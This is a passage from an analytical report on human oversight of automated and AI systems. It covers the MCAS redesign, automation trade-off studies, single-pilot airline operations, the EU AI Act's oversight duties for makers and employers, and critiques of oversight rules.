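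The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the new version of MCAS would have stayed off on both. Comparing two sensors cannot show which is wrong, but this hardly matters for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function that an aircraft needs all the time would require a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require all manufacturers of large passenger aircraft, not only Boeing, to consider every alert that might accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action matters most.

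### When a machine should act without approval

| | Positive train control | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | The engineer gets a warning, then the brakes act | Five seconds between a pilot's correction and the next movement |
| Safe state | A stopped train | None that the aircraft could reach by stopping |
| Evidence | Position, speed, track map and movement authority | One sensor |
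| What the crew knows | The system warns the engineer before it brakes | No indication that MCAS was acting |

A machine should act without approval when a person cannot be relied on to respond in time and the action leaves everyone reasonably safe even if the machine is mistaken. Lack of time is the usual reason for letting a machine act first, but it is not enough alone. MCAS acted faster than any pilot could have approved, and this only made its mistakes harder to deal with.

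PTC usually meets both conditions. An unnecessary stop makes the train late, but it can also be dangerous. The train might block a level crossing or halt in a tunnel that is filling with smoke, and hard braking can injure standing passengers. These dangers justify a way to move the train again after it stops, but they are a poor reason to let an engineer cancel the braking at 60 mph.

When no safe state exists, the machine should act only on much stronger evidence. One faulty sensor should not be able to trigger an action that can destroy the aircraft. The crew must also be able to see that the machine is acting, overpower it with the ordinary controls, and switch it off without losing anything else they need. The redesigned MCAS comes much closer to meeting these requirements than the original did.

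Aircraft can meet these conditions for some manoeuvres. Collision-avoidance systems warn pilots of other aircraft and issue instructions to climb or descend, which the autopilot can carry out on some aircraft. The manoeuvre is short, and waiting for approval could be fatal.

### More automation and worse recovery

Approval may also matter because of its effect on the person who gives it. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work or did more within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated how closely the rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to 1.

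| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work but tended to make people worse at taking over when the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Five experiments found that situation awareness declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The reduction in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

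The trade-off looked steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed that boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. People who still choose the action themselves seem to keep a better grasp of what is going on. This would be a strong reason to let a worker choose if the −0.90 were better supported, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure.

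Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested for it. The pattern seems plausible for simple tasks, but these correlations are not a sound basis for predicting how an experienced crew will perform.

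The experiments also measured how well people took over after automation stopped working. MCAS, by contrast, kept working on bad data, so the pilots had to counteract it while flying the plane. Slides published by NASA suggest that people cope better with failures if the system shows what it is doing. The 2014 analysis found no sign that the type of display made a difference but said it had too few experiments to rule out an effect. The Lion Air crew would surely have benefited from knowing which system was moving the stabiliser.

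### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules now require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. With only one, there would be no second pilot to check the automation and the pilot who is flying.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded from a research project that, with current cockpits, such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the detailed reasons.

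A pilot flying alone while the other sleeps may fall ill. In one simulation study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Existing sensors are less reliable than a fellow pilot, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for illogical inputs may not detect the problem during a long cruise, when the pilot need not touch the controls. The aircraft would have to fly itself safely until the sleeping pilot could take over, and that pilot might be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking (sleep inertia).

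Flying alone also makes cross-checking difficult. In a simulator experiment, a pilot who was alone during a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error after the second pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of check. An automatic collision-avoidance manoeuvre could also surprise a lone pilot, who would have no colleague to help make sense of it.

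Toilet breaks are one of the more ordinary obstacles. The pilot would have to stay strapped in, alone, for two to two and a half hours at a time, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

In another simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire about as well when one pilot had been resting, though they said it was hard to start working as a team again. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of all their planned systems, so future cockpits might solve some of these problems. EASA now wants to see the benefits of new cockpit technology proven with two pilots first. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency has moved its decision back from 2027. The pilots' union ALPA, which opposes smaller crews, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for them has not ended.

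On 28 September 2026 the FAA said it would end exemptions that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citations built for two (National Law Review, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, 2026). The agency had found falsified records and improper training. It also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. Because both groups had only one pilot, the comparison suggests that these jets are harder to fly alone, but it does not show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

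## The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a single rule on human oversight for the AI systems it treats as high-risk, from face recognition cameras to software in lifts. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can decide for one type of cockpit at a time what pilots must be able to see and switch off. The EU rule divides the work of oversight between the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the workers this report covers, the deployer is normally their employer.

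### What the maker must build

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. A maker can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

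1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The power to override is formal authority, and understanding the system's limits helps make it effective. Awareness of automation bias probably helps least, since the students in Skitka's study followed bad advice from an aid they already doubted.

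### What the employer must provide

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes close to defining effective authority, but it does not mention time or protection from reprisals. "Support" could cover both, but an employer might object that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources when carrying out the maker's oversight measures.

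Article 26 also does not require the overseer to be on site. A company could assign oversight to someone in an office who sees only the data the system receives, and leave the worker beside the machine with no formal role.

Employers must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty gives workers no right to refuse. However, the Act allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A country could therefore give nurses the override rights that American unions have sought through contracts.

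### The rule applied to a lift brake

Suppose that the lift technician's software is part of the lift's controller and returns the car to service unless she stops it. If it wrongly passes a failing brake, somebody could die, so it would probably count as high-risk. The Act does not spell out what the maker and the lift company must do in such a case, but a reasonable reading might be:

| Requirement | Maker | Lift company |
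|---|---|---|
| Know the limits | State that the software cannot smell burning, and how often it misses failing brakes | Train her to inspect a brake without the software |
| Resist automation bias | Let her enter a finding before the verdict appears | Require her to do so |
| Interpret the output | Show the readings behind "sound" and when the sensors took them | Teach her what normal readings look like |
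| Override | Provide a control that keeps the lift out of service | Let her use it without the client's permission |
| Stop | Make the controller halt with the brake clamped | Make sure she knows the procedure |
| Monitor | Log the software's verdicts and her overrides | Keep the logs and report dangerous errors |

The company could provide everything in its column and still allow her only twelve minutes for an inspection that takes forty. It would then struggle to argue that it had given her the necessary support, but neither article sets a minimum time that she could cite.

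The duty to suspend use may help her more. If she finds a dragging lining despite a "sound" verdict, the company has to consider whether the same error could occur in other lifts. Her finding could then lead the company to suspend the software throughout its operations, whereas an override would affect only the lift in front of her.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition by street cameras. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph.

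The second check reduces false matches but also loses some true ones. Suppose each reviewer confirms 30 per cent of false matches and rejects 10 per cent of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent of the false matches, but at least one will reject 19 per cent of the true ones. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figures stay at 30 and 10 per cent. The reduction in false matches therefore depends on the reviewers checking "separately", so an agency should keep the first reviewer's answer from the second.

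The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where European or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police and immigration officers, whose mistakes can get people detained. The exception makes some sense for an officer working alone, since the person being identified might leave before a second reviewer responds. But a colleague at a desk could often compare two photographs within a minute or so, and a country could require this check wherever the officer has a working connection.

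Article 26 requires police who search recorded images for a face to get authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the software's output. This resembles Detroit's rule on arrests, but Detroit also forbids a lineup that directly follows a match. Under the European wording, police might argue that a witness who picked a lookalike found by the software out of a lineup had supplied the second piece of evidence.

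### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains two ways a system can become high-risk. The system may be a product listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

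Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, never as a reason to classify them as lower-risk. A maker therefore cannot avoid the rules by describing its product as only giving advice.

A maker cannot always avoid the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by describing its product as a convenience. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft classifies software that times a lift's doors as high-risk, because a failure could endanger people even if the maker only meant to save time. The 2026 amendment to the Act kept this test.

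The examples for infrastructure are less convincing. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats AI that adjusts traffic lights or senses water pressure as high-risk. It excludes predictive maintenance for gas pipelines because separate safety systems remain in place, and patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems. It also excludes software that warns an electricity control centre of a coming outage, on the ground that a false warning does not itself cause one.

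That reasoning covers false alarms but not omission errors. An operator who has come to rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble and miss an outage that the software does not predict. A heating plant might cut its workers' rounds once it has robots, as American railroads cut track inspections once they had automated measurement. The maker must classify the robot by its intended purpose before selling it, when the workers may still be making their rounds. The plant would take on the maker's duties if it changed that purpose in a way that made the robot high-risk, but it could probably cut the rounds without changing the purpose.

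The examples are also hard to reconcile with the principle that having a human in the loop makes no difference to whether a system is high-risk. One excluded system detects anomalies in a power grid for an operator to check. A high-risk system detects anomalies to support an operator's decisions about shutting down parts of the grid. A maker could have trouble telling which description fits its product.

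Software that scans school camera footage for guns, as at Kenwood, does not obviously fit any of the eight areas, because it identifies objects rather than people. The software that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen would probably count, since Annex III includes systems that classify such calls.

### Machines, cars, trains and aircraft

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to much of the most dangerous physical work. They apply to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Cars, trains and aircraft are in Section B, where lawmakers leave oversight mainly to the rules for each industry. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

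The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, reflecting the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and several of the maker's other duties. These requirements need not reflect Article 26. The maker of an AI safety system for a factory press would therefore have to design the system so that people can oversee it, but the factory would have no matching duty under the AI Act to give the technician training, authority and support. Workplace safety law might fill part of this gap. For aviation, regulators need only take the Act's design requirements "into account".

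### Dates, standards and guidance

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It delayed Articles 14 and 26, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not change their wording. The table shows the new dates for systems like those in the earlier cases, assuming that each qualifies as high-risk.

| System | Source of the oversight rule | Applies from |
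|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on street cameras | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that classifies emergency calls | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Polyp detection and sepsis alerts | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety software in lifts | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety software in factory machines | Machinery rules that reflect Article 14 | By 2 August 2028 |
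| Safety software in cars, trains and aircraft | Rules for each industry | No single date |

A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis tool in 2029 that was not designed to comply with Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities, such as police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

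Article 14 could also apply less fully to some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify when makers of Section A products may skip parts of the Act because other European law already gives equal or better protection. This could affect lifts and medical devices, though the amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection.

Makers still lack a settled way to show that they comply. A harmonised standard would help, because a maker that followed it could presume it had met the legal requirement. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), three of the planned standards were open for public comment in May 2026, none of them on human oversight. A draft on oversight followed in August, and comments closed on 7 October, according to the German standards body DIN's page for its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN describes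 the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not specific to any sector. A lift company or hospital may therefore find little in it about staffing.

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, already explains Article 14 to companies in its *Human oversight guideline*.

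The amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, so the softer rule should not excuse a lack of training for them.

### Ben Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. The policies still make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed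 to catch it, as Uber's critics think happened to Rafaela Vasquez.

Whether a weak oversight rule does harm on balance depends on what would have happened without it. A nurse who catches one error in five is an improvement if the hospital would have bought a poor tool anyway, but if the promise of human oversight persuaded the hospital to buy it, patients may be worse off than without the rule. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of Article 14, arguing that there is no evidence that such oversight works.

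Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires more than a person's presence. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". It also directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. A maker therefore cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system and rely on a nurse to correct it. The Act places the duties on the maker and the employer, which makes it harder for them to put all the blame on the worker.

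The reply fits the text of Article 14, but the article sets no measure of whether oversight is effective. It requires the maker to enable people to notice faults and override outputs, without expressly requiring evidence that they do. A maker could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and the overseers might still accept almost every wrong output. Much now depends on whether the standards and guidelines require such evidence.

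Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms also seems too broad for physical work. He wrote about government decisions, which officials often make from files. A technician who can measure a brake lining has a better chance of catching an error. Even the reviewers at Kenwood rejected a false alert using only an image.

### Asking for evidence

Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The joint tests that Morey and colleagues use with nurses could provide such evidence for on-site work.

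A standard could, for instance, require overseers to catch at least 80 per cent of a system's dangerous errors. If technicians caught 88 of 100 wrong verdicts in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 80 to 93 per cent, so they would just pass. But if the software is wrong once in 100 inspections, collecting 100 errors would take about 10,000 ordinary inspections. Testers would therefore have to select cases they knew the software had got wrong. They should mix these with many correct verdicts, because people who meet an error every few minutes are likely to be more alert than they would be at work.

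A maker's test would also be weak evidence about oversight at a company that allows twelve minutes per lift. The employer would need its own evidence, such as occasional repeat inspections by a second technician who has not seen the first result. This would cost money, and small firms would object. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the overseer needs a real job and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after".

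### The American rule for clinical software

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026.

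The FDA warns about automation bias and treats urgent decisions differently, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. The agency generally still regulates software meant for such decisions. This approach addresses lack of time more directly than Articles 14 and 26 do. A European guideline could similarly require stronger evidence that oversight is effective when the worker has only minutes or seconds to decide.

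But a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may still miss an error in it, as the Ohio experiment showed.
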